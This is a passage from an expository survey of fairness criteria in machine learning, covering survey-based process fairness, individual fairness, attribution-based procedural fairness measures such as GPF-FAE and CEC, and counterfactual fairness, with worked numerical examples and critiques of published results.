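*Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning* (Belitz, Jiang and Bosch, 2021) describes a later method that uses an adjustable weight instead of a fixed limit. The weight determines how heavily unfairness counts against accuracy.

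### Whose approval counts

A majority can approve of an injustice, so a lender that used race in its decisions would score well on process fairness if most people in its town thought this was fair. The measure also gives little weight to a small group's objections, however serious they are. Black people made up 51% of the defendants in the COMPAS data but only 3 of the 100 respondents in the 2016 survey. Even if all 16 non-white respondents had objected to a feature, its approval would have fallen by at most 16 percentage points.

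Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed Mechanical Turk workers but do not claim that they are the right people to ask, and note that a designer could survey experts or any other group. Surveys can provide information missing from the data, such as whether people consider a question an invasion of privacy. Using the answers as a standard of fairness requires a further argument. One possible argument is that people are entitled to a say in how institutions judge them, but that is a reason to ask defendants and their communities before asking strangers online.

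Different populations give different answers about which features are fair to use. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020, later revised), by Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues, reports a December 2021 survey of 329 Americans. Very conservative respondents rated the use of features in bail decisions about one point fairer on a seven-point scale than very liberal respondents did. For juvenile records, the difference was about 1.5 points. People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile records at least 0.7 points less fair than people who had not. Political groups ranked the features in nearly the same order, but a limit on unfairness depends on how many people object, so the same classifier could still pass in one county and fail in the next.

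The answers also depend on how researchers ask. *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021) found with 80 participants that the choice of chart changed how fair a feature seemed. Respondents in the December 2021 survey took about five minutes on average. Participants in *I think this is fair* (2025) spent about 20 minutes choosing and ranking the features that a fairness assessment should protect, and about 55 more minutes matching them to measures. Slower methods may produce more considered judgments, but they are harder to repeat for every new classifier.

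### Acceptable features, unacceptable use

*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) defends process fairness by arguing that model errors and biased data can't distort it, because it does not depend on a model's outputs. This is true of feature-apriori fairness, but for the same reason the measure can't detect those errors. For example, a faulty classifier that treated prior offences as a sign of low risk would keep its 95% approval.

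A model can also misuse features in less obvious ways. Even if everyone accepts debt and income as inputs, it could penalize debt more heavily in one group, as in Popoola and Sheppard's example of two otherwise identical applicants. A model without access to the group could approximate this by penalizing debt more heavily in certain postcodes. Respondents who judge one feature at a time cannot object to such a combination, and they may also imagine a different use from the real one. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) hypothesizes that people judge fairness mainly against their own understanding of how a system works and which features it relies on.

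The measure can also be too strict. In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that a model trained with a sensitive feature may still reach its decisions in the same way for both groups, and they give a counterexample from an experiment on the COMPAS data. They add that surveys are expensive and hard to extend to new tasks. They propose instead to compare how the model reaches its decisions about similar people from different groups.

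## Treating similar people alike, in outcome and in reasoning

The idea of comparing similar people is older than the idea of comparing how a model reasons about them. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Under this criterion, the distance between two people's decisions may not exceed the distance between the people:

D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L × d(x, x′), for every pair of people x and x′

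Here d measures how different two people are for the decision at hand, and D measures how different their decisions are. The constant L sets how much decisions may differ per unit of difference between people. L can stay at 1, because doubling it has the same effect as doubling every value of d.

Suppose a bank defines the distance between two applicants as the difference in their incomes divided by $100,000, plus the difference in their debts divided by $50,000. One applicant earns $50,000 and owes $10,000, and another earns $54,000 and owes $12,000, so the distance between them is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the bank approves the first with probability 0.74 and the second with probability 0.68, the probabilities differ by 0.06, which is within the limit of 0.08. If the bank instead approved the second with probability 0.60, the probabilities would differ by 0.14, and the bank would violate the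 criterion.

The decisions in this example are probabilities because any fixed cutoff gives opposite decisions to similar people on either side of it. A bank that approves everyone with a score above 0.7 would give the first applicant a loan and refuse the second, a difference of 1 between people who are only 0.08 apart. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the classifier decide partly at random, with probabilities that change gradually. Wang and colleagues use a simpler version of the criterion that compares only people whose distance is below some threshold. If that version required identical decisions, a chain of applicants, each slightly richer than the last, would force the same decision on the poorest and the richest.

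Individual fairness limits the gap between two groups' approval rates only to the extent that the groups are alike. Suppose two groups of equal size can be paired off, one member from each, with an average distance of 0.05 within pairs. With L = 1, their approval rates can differ by at most 5 percentage points, because the gap between the averages can't exceed the average gap within pairs. If even the best pairing leaves an average distance of 0.40, the rates may differ by up to 40 points. A bank can also satisfy the criterion by rejecting everyone.

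### Choosing the distance

The main objection to individual fairness is that choosing the distance requires a moral judgment about which people count as similar. Consider the lender that approved men with a clean payment history but judged women by their husbands' jobs. If the distance depends on payment history alone, a man and a woman with clean histories are at distance 0, and the lender violates the criterion whenever it treats them differently. But if the distance measures men by their payment history and women by their husbands' jobs, the same lender satisfies the criterion.

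The formula allows the second distance. It should be rejected because a husband's job is an improper basis for judging a woman's credit, but the criterion was supposed to help us decide that.

Banning distances that treat groups differently would not solve the problem, because a fair comparison may require knowing a person's group. In the diabetes example, a distance based on age and body mass index would treat an Asian American patient and a white patient with the same values as alike, while a distance based on risk would place the Asian American patient closer to a heavier white patient. The word "awareness" in Dwork and colleagues' title reflects this point.

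In their survey of explanation fairness, Popoola and Sheppard describe the distance as a way to encode expert knowledge about which differences are relevant. Data can correct an expert who is wrong about what predicts default, but can't settle whether a bank may hold a relevant disadvantage against someone who didn't choose it. Dwork and colleagues suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organization could set the distance and keep it open to public criticism, which would at least make the judgment visible.

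### Splitting a prediction into contributions

Individual fairness compares only decisions, so it allows a model to approve two similar applicants for different reasons. Wang and colleagues replace the decision in the criterion with a description of the decision process, Φ. If two applicants x and x′ are similar, meaning d(x, x′) is close to 0, the distance between Φ(x) and Φ(x′) should also be close to 0. In the group version of their definition, x and x′ must come from different groups.

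Feature attribution can describe how a classifier reaches a decision. The Shapley value, an attribution method from game theory, measures each feature's contribution by revealing a person's features one at a time and recording how the expected prediction changes. Suppose a model's average score is 0.50. For one applicant, the expected score is 0.70 given only their income, 0.40 given only their debts, and 0.66 given both.

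| Order of revealing | Contribution of income | Contribution of debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debts | 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 | 0.66 − 0.70 = −0.04 |
| Debts, then income | 0.66 − 0.40 = +0.26 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| Average | +0.23 | −0.07 |

The average contributions add up to 0.16, the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. For a model with n features, the contribution of feature j is

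φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. Twenty features have over a million subsets, so the popular method SHAP usually estimates these values instead of calculating them exactly.

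Correlated features make attributions harder to interpret. Suppose a model uses only an applicant's district, and the north is home to everyone in group 1 and nobody else. The average score is 0.50, and northern applicants get 0.20. Either the district or the group is enough to predict the lower score, so the formula splits the −0.30 difference equally and assigns −0.15 to each, even though the model ignores the group. Versions of SHAP that treat features as independent assign the full −0.30 to the district. Popoola and Sheppard point out that an attribution can therefore divide the credit between a protected attribute and its proxies in a way that misrepresents the cause.

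Integrated gradients is another attribution method, for models such as neural networks whose score changes smoothly with the features. It starts from a reference person, called the baseline b, moves in a straight line to the applicant x, and adds up each feature's effect on the way:

IGⱼ(x; b) = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

The derivative ∂f/∂xⱼ is the rate at which the score changes with feature j, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant. The contributions add up to f(x) − f(b). If the score is a weighted sum of the features, each contribution is the feature's weight times its distance from the baseline. With incomes in thousands of dollars and a weight of 1, an income of $60,000 contributes 10 against a baseline of $50,000 but 5 against a baseline of $55,000. The choice of baseline causes problems for some of the fairness measures below.

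### Comparing two sets of attributions

Wang and colleagues call their measure GPF-FAE, for group procedural fairness based on feature attribution explanation. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Pick 50 people at random from one group and find the most similar person to each in the other group. Repeat this in the other direction, giving 100 pairs.
2. Use SHAP to calculate the attributions for all 200 people.
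3. Measure how far the two groups' attributions differ in distribution. The measure, called maximum mean discrepancy, compares how similar attributions are within each group with how similar they are across groups.
4. Shuffle the group labels of the 200 attributions many times and repeat the measurement. The score is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

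The score is therefore a p-value. If 619 of 1,000 shuffles gave a difference at least as large as the real one, the score would be 0.619. A model with a score of 0.05 or less counts as unfair.

Wang and colleagues tested the measure on one synthetic and eight real datasets. For each, they built a model that should pass, using only features weakly correlated with the protected attribute, and one that should fail. The gap in the table is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions.

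| Dataset | Score, model meant to pass | Gap | Score, model meant to fail | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US incomes) | 0.943 | 0.079 | 0.012 | 0.180 |
| Dutch census | 1.000 | 0.140 | 0.000 | 0.355 |
| LSAT (law students) | 0.990 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.267 |
| COMPAS | 1.000 | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.367 |
| German Credit | 0.525 | 0.047 | 0.000 | 0.117 |
| KDD (US census) | 1.000 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.104 |
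| Bank marketing | 0.994 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.150 |
| Credit card default | 0.993 | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.126 |
| Synthetic | 1.000 | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.251 |

The measure separated the models correctly on all nine datasets, but this test was easier than it looks. Wang and colleagues confirmed that a model was unfair by checking that SHAP gave the protected attribute opposite effects in the two groups, so a measure that compares SHAP attributions between groups was almost bound to find a difference. They also ran a more gradual test, in which they raised the weight on the protected attribute in simple linear models in 50 small steps. On every dataset, the score fell as the weight rose.

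Most surprisingly, an ordinary COMPAS model, trained only for accuracy and with race among its inputs, counts as fair with a score of 0.619. Yet its rates of predicted reoffending differed by 0.239 between African American and other defendants, while the gap in the recorded labels was 0.132. An ordinary model on the LSAT data also passed, with a score of 0.422 and a gap of 0.201.

Wang and colleagues use the COMPAS model as a counterexample to Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' definition of process fairness, but the two groups' definitions measure different things. A defendant can object to a court's use of race even if the model gives race little weight.

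The reverse mismatch also occurs. In the table, the Adult model that was meant to fail scored only 0.012, but its true positive rates for men and women differed by 0.099, just within the 0.10 limit that Wang and colleagues use for fair outcomes.

### Measuring the angle between two people's attributions

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, propose a measure for individual applicants called Counterfactual Explanation Consistency (CEC). Its calculation also begins with matching:

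1. Experts list the features that may properly determine credit, such as income and existing debt, and leave out strong proxies such as postcode.
2. A program matches each person with the person from the other group who has the same label and the most similar values of those features.
3. Integrated gradients gives the attributions for both people from one baseline, the average person with the first person's label and group.
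4. The program scales each set of attributions to a length of 1, giving g and g′, and halves the distance between them.

If θ is the angle between the two sets of attributions, then

CEC = ½‖g − g′‖ = ½√(2(1 − cos θ)) = sin(θ/2)

The score is 0 when the attributions point in the same direction, 0.71 when they are at right angles, and 1 when they are opposite. A model's overall score is the average across people. Matching on the label is meant to prevent a real difference in creditworthiness from being mistaken for different reasoning. However, Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that banks observe repayment only for applicants they approved.

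They then sort people into four classes, according to whether the matched pair received the same decision and whether the model's reasoning was the same for both. They are most concerned with the "same decision, different reasoning" class, which comparisons of outcomes can't detect. The size of this class depends on how large a difference in attributions counts as different reasoning, a cutoff that the class definitions don't specify.

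An experiment on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records with sex as the protected attribute, compared an ordinary neural network with three standard corrections and with a network trained to reduce its CEC score.

| Model | CEC score | Same decision, different reasoning | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.559 | 67.9% | 0.210 |
| Features altered before training | 0.536 | 90.7% | 0.339 |
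| Separate thresholds for each group | 0.547 | 91.6% | 0.182 |
| Training under a fairness constraint | 0.544 | 89.9% | 0.212 |
| Training to reduce CEC | 0.208 | 17.1% | 0.018 |

The equalized-odds gap is the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates. Training for consistency changed the attributions a great deal, since a CEC score of 0.559 corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees and 0.208 to about 24 degrees. It also lowered the score from 0.478 to 0.083 on the Adult data. On American mortgage applications from 2024, the score fell from 0.360 to 0.159 according to the results table, but to 0.26 according to the text.

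The figure of about 90% needs careful interpretation because over 90% of people already had different reasoning in the uncorrected model, including a further 24% who also had a different decision. The three corrections left the CEC score almost unchanged and mainly made the decisions within each pair agree. They also didn't produce fair outcomes on this dataset, since only the separate thresholds reduced the equalized-odds gap, and only slightly. The results support the claim that these corrections don't align a model's reasoning, but German Credit is a poor example of a model with fair outcomes and unfair reasoning.

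Popoola and Sheppard also suggest that consistent reasoning leads naturally to fair outcomes. In one experiment on German Credit, they trained a model for accuracy and consistency without a penalty for unequal error rates. Its equalized-odds gap was exactly 0, and its F1 score was 0.8235. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, so it rewards a model for finding creditworthy people without approving too many others. In German Credit, 70% of applicants are creditworthy, so approving every applicant would give a precision of 0.7, a true positive rate of 1, and the same F1 score of 2 × 0.7 × 1 / 1.7 = 0.8235.

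The reported figures are therefore exactly those of a model that approves everyone. Such a model has equal error rates only because it gives everyone the same decision, just as a bank that rejects everyone satisfies individual fairness. Popoola and Sheppard note that a strong consistency penalty pushed the model towards nearly constant predictions. When they added a penalty for unequal error rates, the F1 score was 0.8352 and the gap was 0.0696, so that model did distinguish between applicants.

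### A single rule can produce different attributions

A positive CEC score does not prove that a model reasons differently about different groups. Take a model that adds two features with a weight of 1 each, for everyone, and use a baseline of 0. One person has the features (2, 1), and the closest match in the other group has (1, 2). Both get a score of 3, and their attributions equal their features. The cosine of the angle between the attributions is (2×1 + 1×2)/5 = 0.8, so the CEC score is

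½√(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 0.32

The model applied one rule to both people. Their attributions differ because one person's score came mainly from the first feature and the other's from the second.

Popoola and Sheppard accept that a model can have a positive score even when it treats groups identically, but reply that match quality limits how large the score can be. They recommend monitoring the distance between matched people and rejecting pairs that are too far apart. In a weighted sum, the difference between two people's raw contributions is the weight times the difference in the feature, so it does shrink as the match improves.

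But CEC compares attributions after scaling them to the same length, which can magnify a tiny difference. If the model stays the same and the baseline moves to (1.5, 1.5), a person with features (1.51, 1.49) has attributions (0.01, −0.01), while a match with features (1.49, 1.51) has attributions (−0.01, 0.01). The two people are almost identical and get the same score, yet their attributions point in opposite directions, so the CEC score is 1, the maximum. The real method uses an average person as its baseline, so applicants close to average are the most exposed to this problem.

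Popoola and Sheppard's own synthetic data suggest that the effect matters in practice. They generated 10,000 people whose labels depended only on financial features drawn independently of the group. The ordinary model ranked people almost perfectly, so it must have come close to the one correct rule for everyone. It still had a CEC score of 0.293, and 39% of people fell into the class of "same decision, different reasoning". Training for consistency lowered the score only to 0.275.

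A low CEC score can also be misleading. Suppose a model gives each of its two features a weight of 1 for men and 2 for women. A man and a woman with the features (2, 1) then get outputs of 3 and 6. Their attributions against a baseline of 0 are (2, 1) and (4, 2), which point in the same direction, so the CEC score is 0.

Two months before CEC, Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, proposed a comparison that needs no matching. They explain the same person's score twice, and each time the baseline is the average person with the same label from a different group. During training, they penalize the difference between the two explanations. Their measure of this difference, where lower is better, fell from 0.190 to 0.066 on German Credit and from 0.191 to 0.054 on Adult.

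This measure also had little connection to equal error rates. Across 140 trained models, its correlation with the equalized-odds gap was 0.244, so the gap accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the measure. On COMPAS, five of the seven methods had the same equalized-odds gap of 0.023, but their scores on this measure ranged from 0.034 to 0.193.

The single-rule problem is more serious for this measure. If members of one group earn $50,000 on average and members of the other earn $55,000, an income of $60,000 contributes twice as much against the first group's baseline as against the second's, even if every applicant faces the same rule. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard show that for a model that adds weighted features, the measure depends on each feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the groups' averages. Training to reduce the measure therefore discourages the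 use of any feature on which the groups differ, including income. That may be a reasonable aim, but it restricts group differences rather than testing whether the reasoning is consistent. In the CEC paper, Popoola and Sheppard call separate baselines a confound and use one baseline for both people instead.

The COMPAS results for the earlier method raise further doubts. The model trained only for accuracy scores 0.193 in the main comparison but 0.030 in a later experiment, where the consistency penalty alone lowered the score only to 0.028. The models in the main comparison also have F1 scores of up to 0.967, while Wang and colleagues' COMPAS models are right about 68% of the time, so one of the inputs may have nearly revealed the label.

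### Matches, proxies and sample size

GPF-FAE depends on good matches too. If the people in each pair are not alike, their attributions will differ even when the model is fair. Wang and colleagues explain the low score of 0.525 on German Credit this way, where they had to find 100 pairs among only 200 people. When they searched all 1,000 records, the average distance within pairs fell from 2.77 to 2.33 and the score rose to 0.708. On the Dutch census data, the score stopped rising once the search covered about 1,200 people.

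They recommend searching at least 1,000 records. For smaller datasets, they generate artificial people who resemble the other group and match each person to the closest one. This improved the results on German Credit, but they still prefer real matches when there are enough, because generating people adds assumptions.

Closer matching can also hide discrimination. GPF-FAE matches people on all their features, including proxies for group membership. Suppose a lender penalizes everyone from a city's northern district, where most of group 1 lives. If each northern applicant from group 1 has a close match among the few northern applicants from group 0, both receive the same penalty for their district, and the lender passes the test.

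In Wang and colleagues' synthetic data, the method identified a proxy as a source of unfairness because the match was imperfect. The proxy followed the group so closely that matched people could hardly ever share the same value.

CEC handles this case better because it matches people only on the approved financial features. It can match two applicants who have the same finances but live in different districts, so a penalty for living in the north will show up as a difference in their attributions. But the result depends on which features someone approves. Popoola and Sheppard count age and number of dependants among the financial features on German Credit, and others might not. Choosing the distance in individual fairness requires the same kind of judgment.

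Another weakness of the GPF-FAE score is that, as a p-value, it depends on sample size as well as the size of the difference. If a coin lands heads 55 times in 100, a test of whether it is fair gives a p-value of about 0.37. If it lands heads 550 times in 1,000, the p-value is about 0.002, although the share of heads is the same. Similarly, a small difference between two groups' attributions may pass with 100 pairs and fail with 1,000.

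Wang and colleagues tried between 10 and 500 pairs. Scores for the models meant to pass stayed similar, but the measure became reliable at detecting the unfair models only as the number of pairs grew. They chose 100 as a compromise between reliability and computing time. A company could use fewer pairs to make an unfair model more likely to pass an audit.

For the same reason, the COMPAS model's score of 0.619 means only that this test, with 100 pairs, did not detect a difference between the groups' attributions. It doesn't mean that the attributions were the same or that the model's process was 62% fair. An estimate of the difference, with its margin of error, would be more informative, and auditors could compare it across samples of different sizes.

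### Attributions that conceal discrimination

A model's developer can also manipulate the attributions. SHAP often calculates a contribution by combining one person's features with values from other people, which creates applicants who are unlikely to exist. In 2020, as Popoola and Sheppard describe in their survey, Slack and colleagues built models that recognize these artificial cases and apply a harmless rule to them, while applying a biased rule to real people. In tests on income and reoffending data, SHAP and a similar method, LIME, produced explanations that looked fair while the models continued to discriminate.

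Popoola and Sheppard conclude that no method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can certify that the model's reasoning is fair. Their proof relies on a model that behaves fairly on the auditor's queries and unfairly on real applications. An auditor who can inspect the program, or compare its answers with records of real decisions, has a better chance of detecting such a model.

Access to the model doesn't protect completely, though. Also in 2020, Dimanov and colleagues adjusted trained models so that the contribution attributed to the protected attribute fell almost to zero while the predictions stayed nearly the same. Wang and colleagues report that the adjusted models still failed demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds.

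Wang and colleagues agree that the contribution of the protected attribute alone is a poor test, because proxies can take over its role, so they test each feature's contributions separately for a difference between the groups. On the Adult data, this test always identified sex and "relationship", whose values include "husband" and "wife".

They then repair the model either by removing these features and retraining it, or by using an extended version of Dimanov and colleagues' technique to reduce the influence of all the features at once. Both repairs raised the GPF-FAE score and narrowed the gaps in outcomes, but slightly reduced accuracy. The narrower gaps are some evidence of a real change, because Dimanov and colleagues' models remained unfair on outcome measures. The higher score is weaker evidence, since the second repair directly suppresses the contributions from which the score is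 calculated.

### Correcting the process or correcting the outcome

In *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) pursued fair reasoning during training. They compared each person's attributions with those of the most similar person in the other group and penalized the difference. Across seven datasets, the average GPF-FAE score rose from 0.158 to 0.917, and the average gap in positive rates fell from 0.191 to 0.122.

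The score and the gap did not always improve together. On LSAT, the gap fell from 0.201 to 0.063. On COMPAS, the score rose from 0.619 to 0.982, but the gap also grew, from 0.239 to 0.261.

Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to bias in the data, and they tested this by separating the effect of data bias from that of the model's reasoning. They transformed six real datasets to remove information about the protected attribute. Models trained on these data with the fairness penalty had gaps of at most 0.053. They then assigned people to groups at random, so group membership was unrelated to anything else, and trained models to reason differently about the two groups. These models had gaps between 0.206 and 0.466, which shows that different reasoning can create large gaps even when the groups are alike.

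They also tried the opposite approach, using three standard methods to reduce the gap in positive rates directly. The gaps shrank, but the models' reasoning generally remained unfair by the GPF-FAE measure. On COMPAS and LSAT, where the ordinary models had passed, the corrected models failed because, according to the attributions, they now used the protected attribute to favour the disadvantaged group, which offset the difference in the data. Similarly, in Hardt and colleagues' second scenario, equalizing the error rates meant giving different scores to people with the same income.

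Whether this offset is unfair depends on why the data differ. Wang and colleagues treat a dataset as biased when positive labels are much more common in one group. This difference could arise because police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, because past discrimination reduced people's incomes and so their ability to repay, or for reasons unrelated to discrimination. Adjusting for group membership might correct an error in the first case, compensate for a disadvantage in the second, and be hard to justify in the third. The attributions could look the same in all three cases, because they describe how the model uses its features, not how the features and labels came about.

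## Counterfactual fairness

A model that uses features such as income and address in the same way for everyone can still pass the effects of race on to its decisions. Counterfactual fairness compares each decision with the one the same person would have received had their race been different and their features changed accordingly.

### The definition

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and protected attribute a,

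P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every decision y and every value a′ that the attribute can take.

Ŷ_{A←a}(U) is the decision that results from setting the attribute to a and running the causal model with background U. The left side is therefore the probability that the decision is y if we set the attribute to a, given that this person has features x and attribute a. Since a is already the person's attribute, this is the probability of the decision they actually face. The right side changes the attribute to a′ but keeps the same evidence after the bar, because what we know about the person still comes from the actual world. In *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018) informally describe the requirement as saying that the prediction for a person would not change if their attribute had been different, "given what we know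 about them".

Calculating the right side takes the same three steps as in the test example (abduction, action and prediction), with the protected attribute in place of coaching.

The definition uses probabilities because x and a may not be enough to infer the background exactly. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) explains that the capital U marks the background as uncertain. Silva also co-wrote the 2017 paper.

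If a bank's rule gives a fixed decision for each combination of x and a, the left side can only be 0 or 1. The right side must equal it, so the decision has to stay the same for every background that fits the evidence. Only a rule that involves chance can satisfy the definition when the decision would change. A lender that tossed a coin for each applicant would satisfy it, even if the coin would have landed differently had the applicant belonged to another group. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version that excludes this case, but found it unclear whether such randomness is unfair.

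### Individual and average effects

Requiring only that the protected attribute make no difference on average would be much weaker than counterfactual fairness. Suppose 100 women apply to a lender, 50 to open nurseries and 50 to start building firms. The lender approves women for nurseries and men for building firms, and rejects everyone else. It approves 50 of the women, and would also approve 50 if they were all men with the same plans. The average effect of sex on approval is zero, yet all 100 decisions would have been different. Kusner and colleagues reject average effects as a fairness standard because discrimination in opposite directions can cancel out.

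Opposite effects can also cancel within a single decision. Silva discusses an example by Plecko and Bareinboim in which gender lowers some workers' performance by one unit, and their employer pays them one unit more than other workers for the same performance. Each worker would earn the same with a different gender, so their pay satisfies counterfactual fairness, although gender affects it in two ways. Silva replies that the 2017 paper was meant for building new predictors, not for auditing existing pay. Someone who objects to only one of the two effects can apply the requirement to that causal path alone.

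### Variables that the attribute does not affect

A predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute A does not affect, directly or indirectly. Kusner and colleagues call these variables non-descendants of A, because no chain of arrows leads from A to them in the causal diagram. The proof follows the three steps for computing a counterfactual. Changing A from a to a′ alters only A and the variables downstream of it, so a decision that depends only on other variables stays the same.

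A predictor can also use a variable that race affects, provided the predictor cancels out the effect. This rarely happens by accident, so the simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only non-descendants of race.

Because a mother's race affects her child's race and not the reverse, a lender could penalize applicants for their mother's race without violating counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues answer that anyone who protects race should also protect the mother's race. The definition takes the list of protected attributes as given, and Silva regards drawing up that list as a value judgement.

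The protected attribute often affects the label itself. Suppose an employer turns away a qualified applicant because of their race, and the applicant, who now has no job, defaults on a loan. A perfect predictor of default would have rejected this person's loan application. It would satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity, but it would not be counterfactually fair, because with a different race the same person would have got the job and repaid the loan.

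A bank could object that the risk of default is real, whatever its cause. Silva accepts that the applicant may not benefit from the loan either, since a failed business could leave them struggling with debt. Silva replies that a higher risk of failure does not make failure certain, and that governments or charities could cover part of the loss when the risk comes from discrimination. This reply depends on help from outside the bank, which a classifier cannot provide.

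### The red car

In Kusner and colleagues' red car example, an insurer wants to predict each driver's accident risk (Y). Aggressive driving (U), which the insurer cannot observe, causes accidents and makes people prefer red cars (X). Members of one race like red cars more than other people do, but they drive no more aggressively and have no more accidents.

Suppose that

X = A + U and Y = U

where A is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and U has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of A. If the insurer leaves out race and fits a straight line to X alone, the slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X, or 1/(0.25 + 1) = 0.8. The line has to pass through the averages, which are 0.5 for X and 0 for Y, so the prediction is 0.8X − 0.4. If the insurer uses both X and A, the best prediction is X − A, which equals U.

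| Driver | Preference for red (X) | Rating from X alone | Rating from X and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, U = 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Group 1, U = 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Group 0, U = 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Group 1, U = 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |

For the driver in group 1 with X = 2, abduction gives U = 2 − 1 = 1. If we set A to 0, X falls to 1, and the rating from X alone falls from 1.2 to 0.4. The rule that ignores race is therefore not counterfactually fair, although it satisfies fairness through unawareness. The rating from the other rule stays at 1 because X and A both fall by 1.

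Leaving out race created the unfairness, since the insurer could no longer tell whether someone liked red cars because of aggression or because of their group. It also made the predictions worse, with an average squared error of 0.2 using X alone, compared with 0 using both X and race.

The fair rule still looks discriminatory if we compare different people. Two drivers with X = 1 like red cars equally, but the one from group 0 gets a rating of 1 and the one from group 1 gets 0. Kusner and colleagues explain that this comparison matches people on their features rather than their backgrounds. The driver from group 0 is more aggressive, but the insurer can infer this from the preference for red only if it knows the driver's group. A regulator might not accept this explanation, because the rule openly uses race and could count as disparate treatment.

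Adding the attribute to the inputs does not always make a predictor fair. In Kusner and colleagues' crime prediction example, race affects where people live, and some neighbourhoods have more arrests because they are policed more heavily. Suppose X now stands for neighbourhood, and recorded arrests follow Y = U + 0.5X. The best prediction from X and A is then 1.5X − A, which equals 1.5U + 0.5A. Someone with U = 1 is rated 1.5 in group 0 and 2 in group 1. A fair predictor would have to use U alone, for instance by rating everyone with U = 1 at 1.5.

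### Learning from inferred backgrounds

Kusner and colleagues' algorithm, FairLearning, trains a predictor on backgrounds that it infers from a causal model. It has four steps:

1. For each person in the training data, use the causal model to work out how probable each background is, given the person's features and attribute.
2. Draw m backgrounds from these probabilities and replace the person's record with m copies, each with one of the backgrounds.
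3. Train a predictor on the enlarged dataset, using only the background and any features that the attribute does not affect.
4. For a new applicant, infer the probable backgrounds in the same way and report the average prediction.

Training looks for the parameters θ that minimize

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(yᵢ, g_θ(Uᵢ, zᵢ)) | xᵢ, aᵢ]

Here g_θ is the predictor, zᵢ contains the features of person i that the attribute does not affect, and ℓ is a loss function such as squared error. E is the average over the backgrounds that fit the person's record, and the m copies approximate this average. Inferring the background requires the protected attribute, so a bank that does not record race cannot use the algorithm in this form.

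Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of assumption, each of which lets the predictor use more information than the last. Level 1 uses only observed features that the protected attribute does not affect. The designer has to know which features these are, but needs no equations. Few or no such features may remain, because race and sex affect so much of a person's life.

Level 2 adds unobserved variables, such as a student's knowledge, and describes how they influence the observed ones. Grades and test scores then give uncertain information about knowledge, and the predictor uses knowledge instead of the scores.

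Level 3 assumes that each feature equals a value calculated from its causes plus an error:

V = f(causes of V) + e

The designer can calculate the error exactly by subtracting the group's average grade from the student's grade, then use it as an input. Suppose the average is 3.0 in one group and 3.3 in another. A student with 3.4 in the first group and a student with 3.7 in the second both have an error of 0.4, so the predictor treats them alike.

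The error covers everything else that affected the grade, including luck, and Level 3 assumes that the student would have had the same luck in the other group. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) instead keeps a person's inferred circumstances fixed but draws the random disturbances again. Its example of a disturbance is a neighbour who distracts someone from their homework. A student with an unusually good grade would then, on average, have a more ordinary one in the counterfactual, even if race had no effect on grades. The paper therefore requires the whole range of possible predictions to stay the same when the attribute changes.

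The averaging in the last step of FairLearning can also violate counterfactual fairness. Suppose half of all students are well prepared. A test detects preparation perfectly in group 0, but everyone in group 1 fails it because it uses unfamiliar language. A predictor that gives 1 to well-prepared students and 0 to the rest is counterfactually fair. For a student in group 1, however, the test result gives no information about preparation, so the algorithm outputs the average, 0.5, whereas the same student in group 0 would have received 1 or 0.

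The reported score is therefore not counterfactually fair, although it estimates a quantity that is. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such averages usually depend on the attribute, but describe this as a difference between individuals. In the test example, however, the same student's score changes with the attribute.

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a newer method that averages the predictions for a person's actual and counterfactual attribute values, weighting each prediction by the probability of its attribute value. For the insurer's rule that used X alone, this gives a driver with U = 1 a rating of (0.4 + 1.2)/2 = 0.8 in either group. Another newer method combines the actual and counterfactual features in a similar way before making the prediction.

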